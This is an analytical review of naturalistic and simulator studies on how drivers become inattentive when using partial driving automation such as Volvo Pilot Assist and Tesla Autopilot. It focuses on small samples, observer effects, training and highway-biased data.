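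The dealership's paperwork gave little detail about the changes. Before the first update, the automated steering often cut out in tunnels, on curves and at exits without lane lines. Afterwards, a researcher who knew the cars well found it available almost continuously on a familiar 60-mile route. The second update strengthened the warnings to hold the wheel, with a picture of two hands, a change of colour from amber to red and repeated tones. Volvo told the researchers that the updates also let drivers steer more before the lane-centring function became inactive.

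Other things also changed for group C. The researchers had taught groups A and B mainly about the limits of the automation. They told group C more about its benefits and demonstrated the automation before the participants drove. The first 20 participants had to commute five days a week, with at least half an hour on the highway each way. The last nine had to drive at least 100 highway miles a week while commuting three or four times. Group C spent 74 coded hours on the road, compared with 36 for group A and 29 for group B.

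Each group used different software, and group C also had its own training and recruitment rules, so no statistical model can separate their effects, even with more drivers in each group. To isolate the effect of the software, the researchers would have needed to recruit and train all drivers in the same way and have them use different versions, preferably at the same time.

Reagan and colleagues doubt that a particular update explains how much people used the automation, since group B used it very little even after the steering had improved. The stronger warnings might explain why group C's drivers took their hands off the wheel for only about 4 seconds at a time, compared with 11 seconds for group A in its later weeks. But group B's drivers drove before the stronger warnings existed and still kept at least one hand on the wheel almost all the time. The second update also cannot easily explain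 why group C did so many other things while driving, because it was meant to keep drivers involved.

The amount of use may be a better explanation. Drivers in group A averaged only 16 coded minutes with Pilot Assist over the month, and drivers in group B about 18. Drivers in group C averaged nearly three hours, two of them in the first two weeks. If complacency grows with hours of use rather than weeks of ownership, group C's drivers may have gone through most of the change in their first few days, which a comparison of two-week periods would miss. In a journal version of the work, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) similarly propose that group C's high exposure to roads where the system performs well may have led to the more immediate increase. They also call group C's behaviour unexpected, so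 this explanation was formed after the results were known and would need to be tested with new drivers.

In the second half of the month, all three groups did more visual-manual activity with Pilot Assist than without it, so this comparison with manual driving does replicate. The differences vary in size, though, and in the statistical models only group B's was significant for this combined measure. Group A's odds were 1.21 times as high with Pilot Assist (interval 0.84 to 1.76), group B's 3.32 times (2.03 to 5.45) and group C's 1.34 times (0.69 to 2.59). If automation had no effect and each group were equally likely to show more or less activity, all three would show more one time in eight.

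The evidence for growth over time is weaker. Groups A and B showed it and group C did not. Since the original finding came from group A, only one of the two new groups replicated it.

The groups' behaviours also differed. In its later weeks, group A handled phones more with Pilot Assist than in manual driving and took its hands off the wheel more. Group B did neither, but ate and groomed more. Phones and the car's own controls made up the largest share of group C's behaviours. Automation may free some attention, which drivers then use as they like. With about ten people in each group, the differences could equally reflect the habits of a few individuals.

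All 29 people drove the same model with the same brand of automation, so the trials cannot show what happens with partial automation in general. Russell and colleagues covered five brands, with 24 drivers for each, but combined their results. Some of those cars kept to the middle of the lane, while others steered only as they approached a lane marking, so the combined results could hide a large effect in one brand and no effect in another. Reagan and colleagues suggest using their own data as a benchmark for a less refined version of the automation, which is reasonable because the cars were from model year 2017.

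### Fourteen newcomers to Autopilot

Tesla updates its cars over the air, and more often than Volvo. Mueller and colleagues list 12 software versions that ran in their Model 3s during the study, with version numbers from 2021 and 2022. They did not examine what the updates changed. Updates probably distorted the results less than in the Volvo trials, because the main comparison was between each driver's first and fourth weeks. If people took part at different times, an update would reach some of them early in their month and others late, adding noise to the weekly trend without pushing it consistently up or down.

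The 14 participants, 12 of them men, had never used partial automation. Autopilot in these cars measured steering force to detect whether a driver was holding the wheel. If it measured none, it showed a visual reminder, then added sounds, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

Mueller and colleagues counted 3,858 alerts. Alerts that ended at the silent stage rose from 793 in the first week to 1,104 in the fourth, while alerts that escalated beyond it fell from 38 to 9. Per mile driven on Autopilot, silent alerts became 26 per cent more frequent and escalated ones 64 per cent less frequent. The researchers infer that drivers learned how long they could do other things before the warnings became unpleasant.

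This is a plausible reading, but the alerts were very unevenly distributed. Drivers received 276 each on average, with a standard deviation of 381, so a minority must have received a large share. The statistical models allowed some drivers to have more alerts than others throughout the month, but assumed that all drivers changed at the same rate. A few heavy users who changed a lot could have produced much of the trend. The rise in silent alerts is therefore less certain than its p-value (below 0.001) implies.

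The lockouts are a clearer case of one person's influence. One driver had 12 of the 16, another had two, two more had one each, and the remaining ten had none. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth. Mueller and colleagues conclude that such measures deter serious misuse, although they acknowledge that most of the lockouts came from one driver. The fall may be largely due to that driver learning. Even the share of drivers with any lockout is uncertain, since 4 out of 14 is compatible with a rate of about 8 to 58 per cent among similar drivers.

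A lockout is also an imperfect sign of complacency. Coders could see the driver's hands in nine of the 16 cases, and in eight of those, at least one hand was already on the wheel when the first alert began. A driver whose hand rests too lightly for the sensor to detect may be watching the road, or may be ignoring both the road and the alerts.

### One crash in 70,384 miles

Russell and colleagues recorded five crashes, but only one happened during the 70,384 miles driven with both functions active. The driver tried to enter a bus-only toll lane and hit its gate at low speed, causing no visible damage. The driver was not distracted, had at least one hand on the wheel and had already overridden the automation by braking.

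If crashes occur independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of seeing one or none is then e^(−λ)(1 + λ), where λ is the number expected in 70,384 miles. This probability falls to 5 per cent when λ is about 4.74, so one observed crash is compatible with a true rate as high as one per 15,000 miles (70,384 divided by 4.74). The corresponding calculation for the lowest plausible rate gives one per 1.4 million miles. The highest plausible rate is about ninety times the lowest, which is too wide a range to support any conclusion about safety.

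The comparison group does not narrow the range. Russell and colleagues saw no crashes in 42,431 miles driven above 40 mph with neither function active. When a study records no events, the upper limit for the expected number is about 3, so the true crash rate in manual driving could also be as high as one per 14,000 miles.

Adding near-crashes to crashes helps a little, giving 13 events with both functions on and 7 with neither on above 40 mph. After allowing for distance, the rate with automation was 1.12 times the manual rate, but a rough 95 per cent interval runs from 0.45 to 2.8, so automation could have halved the risk or more than doubled it. A study with equal mileage in each condition would need about 200 such events, ten times as many as Russell and colleagues had, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 50 per cent increase in the rate. At the manual rate they observed, that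 means nearly half a million miles in each condition.

### When "no difference" means too few drivers

Whether the chance errors of small studies distort the overall picture depends on how researchers and journalists treat the results.

A study's power is the probability that it will produce a statistically significant result if an effect of a given size is real. In the earlier example, automation raised the time spent looking away by 5 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 10 points between drivers. A study of ten such drivers has a power of only 29 per cent, and it would need 34 drivers to reach 80 per cent. Readers who take "not significant" to mean "no effect" will therefore tend to underestimate complacency when studies are small.

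Selecting only the significant results causes the opposite error. If the ten drivers in a sample also have a standard deviation of 10 points, their average increase must reach 7.2 points to be significant. Every such study that reports a significant increase will overstate the true increase of 5 points by more than 40 per cent, even if it was done without mistakes. If journals and news outlets favour significant findings, the literature will make automation look worse than it is.

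The Volvo trials are an example. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), the first ten drivers were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist, once used to it, as in manual driving. After the researchers corrected errors in the video coding, the page gave the figure as 17 times and described it as the change since the beginning of the study. That description is probably a mistake, because in the 2024 report group A's odds of taking both hands off in the second half of the month were 17.4 times those in manual driving, while the change over the month was 9.6 times. Either way, the result comes from about four minutes of hands-free driving with Pilot Assist.

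Neither new group matched the earlier increase in hands-off driving. Group B's drivers almost never took both hands off the wheel, and group C's odds of doing so with Pilot Assist were 8.4 times those in manual driving. The phone-handling result replicated even less well. In 2021 Reagan and colleagues reported a significant increase relative to manual driving, and group A's later odds were 3.4 times as high as in manual driving. But the ratio in group C was 0.99, and group B's drivers did not handle their phones at all while using Pilot Assist in their later weeks. Effects first found in small samples often shrink in later studies, though the changes in software, training and recruitment may also have contributed.

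Testing many outcomes makes it easier to pick out a striking one. The 2024 Volvo report contains 91 comparisons. If automation and time had no effect, four or five would be significant by chance. About 40 were, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, even though the intervals are somewhat too narrow. Reagan and colleagues published all 91, including those that went the other way, so readers can see that the 22-fold rise in group B's odds of eating and similar tasks is one of the most extreme results.

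Manual driving also varies in small samples. *Behavior change over time when driving with adaptive cruise control* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2022) followed another ten volunteers for a month in cars that could control their own speed and following distance. The odds that drivers would handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel rose only in manual driving, but the odds of a broader measure of disengagement rose more with cruise control on. Looking only at the first two behaviours might have suggested that cruise control protects drivers from bad habits.

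Low power does not explain every finding of no difference. Among Russell and colleagues' 120 drivers, the difference in secondary tasks was the opposite of what complacency would predict, and the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's interval for the same drivers excludes any increase. With so many drivers, a rise as large as the 11 points among the owners in that analysis would have been hard to miss, so chance cannot be the main reason the two groups differ.

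## Being watched, trained and instructed

Participants in a naturalistic study know about the cameras, because researchers need their consent to film them. They may drive more carefully than usual, which is known as an observer effect or Hawthorne effect. In many loaned-car studies, the researchers also explain how the automation works and where it fails, and sometimes tell participants how often to use it. An ordinary buyer drives without the cameras and learns about the automation from a dealer, a manual or trial and error.

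### What participants agree to

In the consent form for the NHTSA study, which Russell and colleagues reproduce, Virginia Tech told drivers that equipment in the car would record their faces, voices and location. A sensor would also test the cabin air for alcohol, although hand sanitizer might cause a false positive. The researchers put a placard in the car to warn passengers about the recording, and asked drivers to mention it at the start of any phone call. They also asked drivers not to wear sunglasses unless absolutely necessary, presumably so that coders could see their eyes, and this request would have reminded drivers of the camera whenever it was sunny.

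The form warned participants that the equipment could record evidence of offences, including driving while distracted, and that this carried a legal risk. The researchers reserved the right to remove from the study and report anyone who, for example, habitually ran red lights at high speed. They also promised to encrypt the recordings and replace names with numbers, and assured drivers that "we are not evaluating you in any way". Drivers who believed these assurances could still have avoided using their phones because they were being recorded.

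Participants could also guess what interested the researchers. Before receiving the car, they filled in a questionnaire on 33 risky driving habits, one of which was using a phone, eating or reading at the wheel. They rated how often they did each and how much it raised the risk of a crash. After the training, they rated how far they could rely on the automation "while I am doing something else". The researchers then asked them about it every week.

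Borrowing an expensive car may also restrain people. Participants could not smoke in it and had to keep it clean and free of smells. Someone who eats breakfast while driving her own car may not do so in a borrowed Mercedes, at least at first.

Being watched, trained and instructed probably makes drivers look more attentive than they are in private. The effect on measured complacency is less certain, because the cameras record drivers both with and without automation.

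### How quickly drivers forget the cameras

Researchers often assume that participants soon forget the cameras. An early basis for this assumption is the 100-Car study, which Virginia Tech ran around Washington before partial automation existed. A project summary (Virginia Tech, 2005) lists as one of the equipment's features that it appeared to have "minimal effect on driving patterns" after the first hour.

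*The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study* (Dingus, Klauer and colleagues, 2006) describes recordings of severe drowsiness, impairment, aggressive driving and traffic violations. Drivers who behave this way on camera are probably not thinking much about the camera, but the recordings cannot show how much more often they would have behaved this way unobserved.

The 100-Car team also looked for changes over time by counting crashes, near-crashes and lesser incidents over the first 50 hours and over 50 weeks. They compared the early periods with the average for hours 41 to 50 or weeks 41 to 50, when they expected drivers to be most used to the car and the equipment. This method can detect an observer effect that fades, but not one that lasts, because the team was still filming drivers in the late periods. It also measures dangerous events rather than individual behaviors, which could return to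 normal at different times. A driver might brake normally again within an hour but still avoid texting.

In *Naturalistic Data Collection of Driver Performance in Familiar and Unfamiliar Vehicles*, Lee, Dingus and colleagues gave leased cars to 22 participants who had been driving their own. They report a higher relative risk during the first four weeks in the leased car than in the driver's own. The participants had already driven with cameras for a year, so the unfamiliar car is the likelier cause. In a loaned-car study, the car and the cameras are new at the same time. If the new car makes driving riskier and the cameras make it more careful, the two effects could partly cancel out.

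A later American project, the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), filmed people in their own cars. Its consent form, published by the National Academies, asked participants to tell anyone else who drove the car about the equipment, and to meet a technician every three to six months to hand over the data. Even long-term participants were therefore reminded occasionally that they were being recorded.

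In SHRP 2, a useful benchmark, drivers did a secondary task in about 52 per cent of ordinary driving epochs, which lasted 6 seconds. When Russell and colleagues shortened their epochs to 6 seconds, their figure was 53 per cent. If four weeks in a closely monitored, borrowed car had strongly restrained drivers, that figure would probably have been lower. However, the two studies had different drivers, cars and dates, and both groups of drivers knew about the cameras.

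Direct comparisons of filmed and unfilmed driving are scarce. The Virginia Tech, Utah and MIT studies of partial automation had no unfilmed group, and researchers probably could not count text messages or glances without a camera. They could compare other measures. If a car already logs its reminders to hold the wheel, the manufacturer could check whether these are rarer in cars with research cameras than in the same model without them. The National Academies' *Evaluating Traffic Safety Campaigns* (2025) describes naturalistic studies as monitoring behaviour "without interference", but without such tests this is partly an assumption.

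### Texting in the first week

The clearest sign of early restraint comes from Cooper and colleagues' Utah study, in which drivers left the automation off one day a week. Texting was exceptionally low in the first week, then much higher and roughly stable in the weeks after. The upward trend was statistically significant (p = 0.001) but did not differ detectably between driving with and without automation (p = 0.796). The model fitted a straight line across the weeks, so the low first week alone could have produced the whole trend.

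Something seems to have discouraged texting for about a week, whether or not the automation was on. It may have been the cameras, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge a possible Hawthorne effect. But the participants were also driving an unfamiliar car and had just completed a training session and an on-road evaluation. The sample also changed, with video from 26 drivers in the first week, 30 in the second and 12 in the eighth.

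Fidgeting, which the team defined to include eating and drinking as well as touching the face or hair, also increased over the weeks. Again, there was no detectable difference between driving with and without automation (p = 0.583). For all secondary tasks combined, the paper gives a p-value of 0.031 for this difference, but the test statistic printed beside it (F = 1.18) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.3, so the published p-value is probably a misprint.

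These results are evidence against the idea that automation caused most of the growth in secondary tasks, but a study of 30 drivers could easily miss a moderate contribution.

The cars' warnings to hold the wheel or watch the road also became more frequent over the weeks (p = 0.002). Drivers may have been trusting the automation more, or worrying less about the cameras. A comparison with manual driving cannot help separate these explanations, because the cars gave the warnings only when the automation was on.

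### When fading restraint looks like complacency

If the cameras restrain drivers at first and the effect then fades, inattention will rise during a study, just as it would if drivers were growing complacent. Suppose, with invented figures, that drivers text for 1 per cent of the time with automation in their first week and 4 per cent in their fourth. A researcher who looked only at automated driving might attribute the increase to complacency.

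Researchers can check whether automation explains a rise in texting by comparing it with the change in manual driving, a method called difference in differences. If texting rises from 1 to 4 per cent in both, the extra growth with automation is zero, and the cause is probably something common to both kinds of driving, such as drivers forgetting the cameras. If texting instead rises from 1 to 2 per cent in manual driving and from 1 to 6 per cent with automation, the extra growth is (6 − 1) − (2 − 1), or 4 percentage points. Only this second pattern suggests that automation is the cause.

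The Utah texting results look like the first pattern, while some of the Volvo results from IIHS and MIT look more like the second. In group B, visual-manual activity rose sharply when drivers used Pilot Assist but fell when they drove manually. If drivers had forgotten the cameras, it should have risen in both conditions, so forgetting is a poor explanation, although the group used Pilot Assist very little in its later weeks.

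However, the check works only if the cameras reduce texting by the same number of percentage points in both kinds of driving. Suppose that, without cameras, drivers would text 2 per cent of the time in manual driving and 6 per cent with automation from the first day. In the first week the cameras hold both figures down to 1 per cent, and by the fourth week drivers have forgotten them. Recorded texting would rise from 1 to 2 per cent in manual driving and from 1 to 6 per cent with automation, as in the second pattern. Automation does increase texting in this example, but without cameras the increase would have been 4 percentage points throughout.

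The check can fail even if the cameras reduce texting by the same proportion in both modes. If they halve texting in the first week, the study would record rates of 1 per cent in manual driving and 3 per cent with automation that week, and 2 and 6 per cent later. The gap would double from 2 to 4 percentage points, although drivers would text three times as much with automation in both periods. Comparing ratios as well as differences would show that the ratio had not changed, but it would not solve the problem of cameras restraining drivers more in one mode than the other.

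Cameras could restrain drivers more when automation is on, because participants know that the researchers are studying the automation and may feel most closely watched when they use it. A study would then underestimate complacency at first and overestimate its growth as the restraint faded. But drivers might instead be more reluctant to be seen texting while steering the car themselves. The cameras would then reduce texting mainly in manual driving, and the study would overestimate complacency.

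The coding by Russell and colleagues offers a few hints about whether drivers were more self-conscious with automation on or off. Drivers danced in 2.9 per cent of epochs with neither function on and 3.1 per cent with both on, so their self-consciousness does not seem to have differed much. But dancing is legal, and drivers may have been more careful about behaviour that could be used against them. Hands-free phone calls, which drivers were supposed to tell the other person were being recorded, appeared in 10.1 per cent of epochs with neither function on and 5.8 per cent with both on. Drivers may have been more restrained with automation on, but the difference could also reflect when and where people make calls.

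The observer effect is also a poor explanation for the conflicting results for owners and newcomers in the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety analysis. Newcomers had only four weeks to get used to the cameras, so they should have been more restrained than owners, who were filmed for a year. But newcomers did secondary tasks more often than owners in manual driving, which does not suggest they were more restrained, even allowing for their longer epochs.

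### A safety driver in the back seat

In some road experiments, researchers ride in the car. This can make drivers more careful, because someone is watching, or less careful, because someone else might prevent a crash.

Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022), in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, studied 30 Volvo employees on public roads in Gothenburg. A researcher in the back seat simulated the automation by driving the car with a second steering wheel and pedals, which the participants could not see. They could see his head and shoulders, and the team told them he was supervising the automation and would intervene only if necessary. A test leader also rode along and gave directions.

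During the simulated automation, participants looked at the road ahead for a median of 41 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent in manual driving. Thirty-eight per cent of their off-road glances lasted more than 2 seconds, compared with 2 per cent in manual driving. The longest lasted about 5 minutes, almost a whole stretch of automated driving.

These figures do not measure complacency with partial automation, because the team told participants that they were not responsible for driving while the automation was on and invited them to bring a phone or magazine. Pipkorn and colleagues also acknowledge that the safety driver may have made long glances away from the road feel safer. Participants did the baseline manual drive alone, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of automation from that of having a safety driver and a test leader in the car.

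If researchers used the same arrangement to study partial automation, a visible safety driver would probably lead them to overestimate complacency, while a test leader who only watched might lead them to underestimate it. The large naturalistic studies avoid both problems by leaving drivers alone in the car after training.

### Encouragement, warnings and demonstrations

Researchers who lend out cars have to explain the automation to participants, partly for safety. Their instructions can change the results even if participants forget about the cameras.

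Encouraging drivers to use the automation increases how much they use it. In the main NHTSA study, Russell and colleagues set participants no target for using it and paid them nothing extra to do so. Participants had both functions on for 43 per cent of the miles they drove above 40 mph. In a smaller study, the same team sent 48 people on a round trip of about 250 miles and told them to use the automation whenever they felt comfortable. They had both functions on for 88 per cent of the distance. The instruction cannot account for the whole difference, because everyone drove a Tesla on a set highway route. In Utah, Cooper and colleagues also encouraged participants to use the automation, and participants used it more than 70 per cent of the time on the interstate. The researchers caution that this may not represent ordinary use.

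Encouraging drivers to use the automation makes total inattention during automated driving look larger than it would be in ordinary use. If complacency grows with practice, it will also appear after fewer weeks. But encouragement could reduce inattention per mile, because a driver who follows the advice may leave the automation on in traffic where she would otherwise have steered herself, and watch the road more closely there than on an empty highway.

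High use also leaves little manual driving for comparison. On the Tesla trips, the 48 drivers covered only 591 miles with neither function on, about 12 miles each. They did a secondary task in 73 per cent of epochs with neither function on and 65 per cent of epochs with both on, but the 73 per cent figure is based on only 66 epochs.

Warnings about the limits of automation probably make drivers more careful, so studies that give these warnings would underestimate complacency among drivers who never hear them. In the main NHTSA study, a researcher visited each participant for about an hour and a half, explained when the systems might fail and told them to keep their hands on the wheel at all times. The training script also included a warning that they "should never fully rely on the onboard systems". Russell and colleagues based the training on what a dealer might tell a buyer, and advise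 readers to take the training into account when interpreting their results.

Despite the warnings, coders found improper use in about 19 per cent of the epochs with automation on, mostly on the wrong kind of road or in bad weather. Drivers had their hands off the wheel in 3.8 per cent of epochs. There was no untrained comparison group, so it is impossible to say how much more improper use there would have been without the training.

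Showing participants what the automation does well probably increases their trust, and so makes them more complacent than drivers who had to discover the benefits themselves. In the NHTSA study, the researcher demonstrated the automation while driving, and then the participant tried it. Participants' average rating of their trust in the steering was 5.59 out of 7 immediately afterwards and 5.36 after a week of driving on their own. The demonstration may have temporarily raised their trust, but the drop is small enough to be due to chance.

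Demonstrations and warnings usually come in the same training session, so their effects may partly cancel out. The Volvo trials cannot show the effect of training, because the third group's software and recruitment rules changed along with its training. To isolate that effect, researchers would have to lend every driver the same car model and randomly assign drivers to hear mainly about its benefits or mainly about its limits.

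## Results from easy highway driving

Most field data on partial automation come from highways in good conditions. Manufacturers designed the early systems for such roads, drivers preferred to use them when traffic was light, and researchers excluded much of the other driving they had recorded. This doesn't matter for questions about automation on clear highways, but it causes errors when people apply the results to a wet evening commute or a city street.

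### How the harder driving drops out

Reagan and colleagues report that Volvo's manual for the 2017 S90 presents Pilot Assist mainly as a way to relax on long trips, on highways and other limited-access roads where traffic flows evenly. Drivers enter and leave these roads only by ramps, so there are no crossroads, driveways or pedestrian crossings. Drivers could also use Pilot Assist elsewhere. But in the NHTSA study of 2016 and 2017, Russell and colleagues found that 89 per cent of the epochs with both functions on came from interstates or divided highways, and 94 per cent were free of rain.

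Drivers also tended to switch functions on in easier conditions. In the same study, the odds that they did so were 18 per cent lower when traffic restricted their movement than when it flowed more freely, and 47 per cent lower in rain than in clear weather. The odds were 2.14 times as high on limited-access interstates as on roads through business or industrial areas.

Drivers were still more likely to use the automation in light traffic on Russell and colleagues' 250-mile Tesla trips, when everyone drove the same highway route. The odds of using it were 1.63 times as high in free-moving traffic as in steady but restricted traffic (interval 1.01 to 2.65). The team ran no trips when the forecast included heavy rain or any snow. *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) reports that drivers in the Utah study also used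 the automation less when driving was more demanding.

Researchers then narrowed the data further. From the Volvo trials of 2016 to 2019, Reagan and colleagues kept only driving above 25 mph on limited-access roads, which carry about a third of the miles travelled in the United States. They also dropped video that was too dark to code, which removed much of the night driving. The Utah team coded only the interstate parts of daytime commutes. *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, a study of 16 Tesla owners, covers free-flowing highway traffic.

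These choices are reasonable because coders need to see a glance to classify it, and similar roads make drivers easier to compare. But the excluded driving gives drivers more to react to. In Russell and colleagues' main study, about a quarter of the miles were below 40 mph, where the researchers did not count the automation as available. Drivers had 40 of the study's 71 crashes and near-crashes at these speeds, all with the automation off. The rate per mile was about four and a half times that of manual driving at higher speeds. Only four of the 40 were crashes, all minor. Three drivers hit a kerb or median, and one had a mishap while parking.

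### Longer glances on a familiar interstate

*The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention* (Gaspar and Carney, 2019) is one of the most cited studies and one of the narrowest. Gaspar and Carney lent ten people a Tesla Model S for a week of commuting on one stretch of busy interstate. They told participants to use Autopilot there as much as they felt comfortable, filmed their faces and coded their glances by hand.

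The drivers spent 74 per cent of their glance time looking at the road ahead and 13 per cent looking at the instrument panel. Their single glances were longer with Autopilot on. Gaspar and Carney also added up the time off the road within each cluster of glances, a run of looks away that come close together. The longest of these totals was also longer with Autopilot on. Gaspar and Carney suggest that automation may make drivers more willing to take occasional, unusually long looks away.

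An average can hide such a change. Ten one-second glances and two five-second glances both take a driver's eyes off the road for ten seconds, but a driver who looks away for five seconds at a time is much more likely to miss a car braking ahead. The instrument panel figure is harder to interpret because the Model S displays Autopilot's status there, so some of those looks were part of supervising it.

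The drivers probably took long glances partly because the road was easy. They commuted on it and knew it well, and cyclists and turning cars were unlikely to cross in front of them. A driver who reads a message there might not risk it on a shopping street. If so, the result overstates how much Autopilot would lengthen glances on harder roads. The study covered only one stretch of interstate, so it cannot test this.

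*Visual attention and steering wheel control* reports that the 16 Tesla owners in free-flowing traffic changed their behaviour as soon as they switched Autopilot on. Glances downward and to the centre of the dashboard rose above 18 per cent, and the proportion of hands-free driving increased by 32 per cent. Again, the drivers had little to watch for except other vehicles going the same way.

Russell and colleagues' two studies weakly suggest that automation's effect on how much drivers look away depends on the road. In the main study, drivers doing a secondary task had their eyes off the road 1.5 percentage points more with automation than without. On the interstate round trip, the difference was 5.2 points (20.8 against 15.6 per cent). Neither difference was statistically significant, and the interstate figure without automation comes from only 48 epochs. Everyone on that trip drove a Tesla,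 so the larger difference could equally be due to the car.

### Mental workload on two highways

Glances cannot show how hard a driver is concentrating. Before and after their weeks of commuting, the 30 participants in Utah drove two sections of highway, one more demanding than the other, with and without automation. Strayer and colleagues measured their workload, the mental capacity that driving took up, with a detection response task, in which people press a button whenever they notice a small signal such as a light or a vibration. Slower responses suggest that driving leaves less attention to spare.

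Drivers' workload was higher with automation than without it, whereas it should have fallen if automation simply let them relax. Strayer and colleagues suggest that the drivers may have been paying more attention to the road. They had never used partial automation before, so they may also have been watching the car to see what it would do.

After six to eight weeks of practice, workload with automation had fallen, at least on the easier section. The researchers interpret this as a loss of attention to driving, but the participants may have learned to supervise the car more efficiently, since most tasks take less effort with practice. The button presses are consistent with both explanations. Recordings of the drivers' brain activity might have helped distinguish them, but these were less sensitive and did not show the same pattern.

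If workload fell with practice on the easier section because drivers were paying less attention, that is evidence that complacency grows faster on easy roads. Researchers who tested only that section would have seen the drop and might have expected the same on all roads.

### The same owners on streets and highways

Anderson, Glaser and Klauer (2024) ran a more direct test in *Evaluation of Eyes Off Road During L2 Activation on Uncontrolled Access Roadways*. They used recordings of 12 Tesla owners around Washington, apparently the same 12 as in the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's 2019 analysis. If so, the recordings date from 2016 to 2018. Glaser works for General Motors, which sells a competing system.

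Drivers also looked away more with Autopilot on when they were on surface streets. The team selected 771 half-minute stretches, some of which ended at a junction. Drivers looked somewhere other than straight ahead for 6.9 of the 30 seconds with Autopilot on, compared with 4.6 seconds with it off. For glances unrelated to driving, the figures were 3.9 and 2.1 seconds. Waiting at red lights does not explain the difference, because the longest single glance was still longer with Autopilot on (1.56 seconds, against 1.11) after the team excluded stretches in which the car stopped.

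Autopilot added 2.9 seconds to the time drivers spent looking away from the road ahead where there was no junction, and 3.7 seconds where they went straight through one. It added only 0.3 seconds when they turned, which could easily be chance. Drivers may have been more careful when turning, but they were probably also steering the car themselves, since Tesla had not yet released its software for city streets.

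Going straight through a junction does not seem to have made these owners cautious. With Autopilot on, they had no full hand on the wheel in 60 per cent of those stretches, compared with 38 per cent with it off. (The coders counted a wrist or a few fingers as "off".)

To compare road types, Anderson and colleagues added 146 ten-second stretches of limited-access road from the same drivers and used only the last ten seconds of each street recording. On limited-access roads, drivers spent 0.95 seconds longer looking at things unrelated to driving when they used Autopilot, compared with 0.30 seconds longer on streets. By these figures, applying a highway result to streets would overstate the effect about threefold.

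The true ratio could be much smaller. A rough 95 per cent interval for the difference between the two increases runs from almost zero to 1.3 seconds. The researchers tested eight measures of looking away, and this was the only one on which the effect of Autopilot differed significantly between road types. The result also depends on using the last ten seconds, when the car reached the junction, if there was one. Over the full half-minute, Autopilot added about 0.6 seconds of looking away per ten seconds of street driving. Highway results therefore probably exaggerate how much drivers look away on streets, but a sample of 12 owners is too small to show by how much.

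### Too few failures to miss

In a study of automated driving, the expected number of failures that drivers miss is:

missed failures = miles driven × failures per mile × probability that the driver misses a failure

Complacency makes drivers more likely to miss a failure, meaning a situation that the automation mishandles without warning. Such failures are very rare on an easy highway, so the number that drivers miss stays close to zero even if they supervise badly.

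Suppose, with invented figures, that the automation fails once every 5,000 miles on highways and that drivers miss one failure in 20. In 70,000 miles there would be 14 failures, and drivers would miss 0.7 of them on average. The study would have about a 50 per cent chance of recording no missed failures. If complacency doubled the share that drivers miss, that chance would still be about 25 per cent. On streets where the automation fails once every 200 miles, the same distance would include 350 failures. The same doubling would then raise the expected number of misses from 17.5 to 35, which would be hard to overlook.

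The 12 near-crashes that Russell and colleagues reported with both functions on illustrate the problem. In nine, the driver braked hard for a vehicle ahead, and in three, another vehicle merged or drifted into the driver's lane. All 12 drivers avoided a crash, and the coders noted distraction in only one case. None of the 71 crashes and near-crashes in the whole study involved an alert to take over the steering. These results are reassuring about how drivers behaved while the automation was working, but a dozen near-crashes provide little evidence of how often drivers would miss a failure.

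Automation switches itself off far more often than it fails without warning. In the Cadillac trials of 2018 and 2019, Super Cruise switched itself off about once every 21 miles. It alerts the driver when this happens, so a quick response shows that the driver noticed the alert, but the same driver might have missed the problem without one.

Other studies exclude failures by design. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* uses 290 occasions on highways when drivers switched Autopilot off themselves in non-critical situations. With Autopilot on, drivers took longer off-road glances and looked less often at off-road places relevant to driving. The model can reproduce this pattern, but its data cannot show whether the drivers would have seen a stationary truck in time.

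Automation failures are so rare in easy highway driving that drivers who would miss one look much like drivers who would catch it. Highway studies therefore tend to understate the consequences of complacency, even when they overstate how much drivers look away.

### A silent failure in a simulated city

Researchers cannot safely make a car fail in real traffic, so they use simulators. Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) ran two simulator studies in Munich in 2024 for *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*. Each participant made five 25-minute drives on an urban commuting route, with a day or two between drives. The simulated car steered, controlled its speed, obeyed traffic lights and let drivers take their hands off the wheel. It warned them if they looked away for more than 5 seconds at once, or for 10 seconds in total within any 30 seconds.

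In the first study, the automation handled everything until the last drive. In the second, it reached a limit five times per drive, for example at certain left turns or in heavy rain. Each time, it alerted the driver to take over and switched off 4 seconds later.

Near the end of the fifth drive, both groups experienced the same silent failure. A construction barrier blocked the lane, with a 10 km/h speed limit sign 50 metres before it. The car did not respond to either, gave no warning and continued to display the automation as active. A driver travelling at 30 km/h had almost 6 seconds between the sign and the barrier.

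| | First study: no limits before the failure | Second study: five announced limits per drive |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 22 | 23 |
| Average trust, out of 5 | 3.54 | 3.21 |
| Time with eyes off the road | About 20% | About 20% |
| Intervened only after the sign, or not at all | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or collided | 8 | 4 |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

Both groups looked away from the road for about a fifth of the time, and this share did not change significantly over the five drives. The drivers who had experienced the automation's limits reacted sooner to the failure (p = 0.039). They had also spent more of their time looking at the instrument cluster, where the messages about the automation appeared. Nkusi and colleagues counted these looks as off-road, so the total did not reflect this difference, and the groups might have seemed equally attentive if the experiment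 had ended before the barrier appeared.

In the first study, long glances seemed to become more common over the first four drives, although the researchers did not test this trend. Glances then became shorter in the fifth drive, before the failure. Nkusi and colleagues suggest that participants may have expected a surprise in the last session. If they did, the experiment probably understated how badly an unsuspecting driver would respond.

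Other features of the experiment could have made the drivers less careful than they would be in traffic. A crash in the simulator could not hurt them, and most were young men. The researchers gave them a tablet with a quiz and videos, and asked them to imagine driving home after a busy day and to make the journey as comfortable as possible. The study had no manual drive for comparison, so it cannot show how many people would have hit the barrier while driving themselves. Three collisions among 45 people are also compatible with a true rate of about 1 to 18 per cent.

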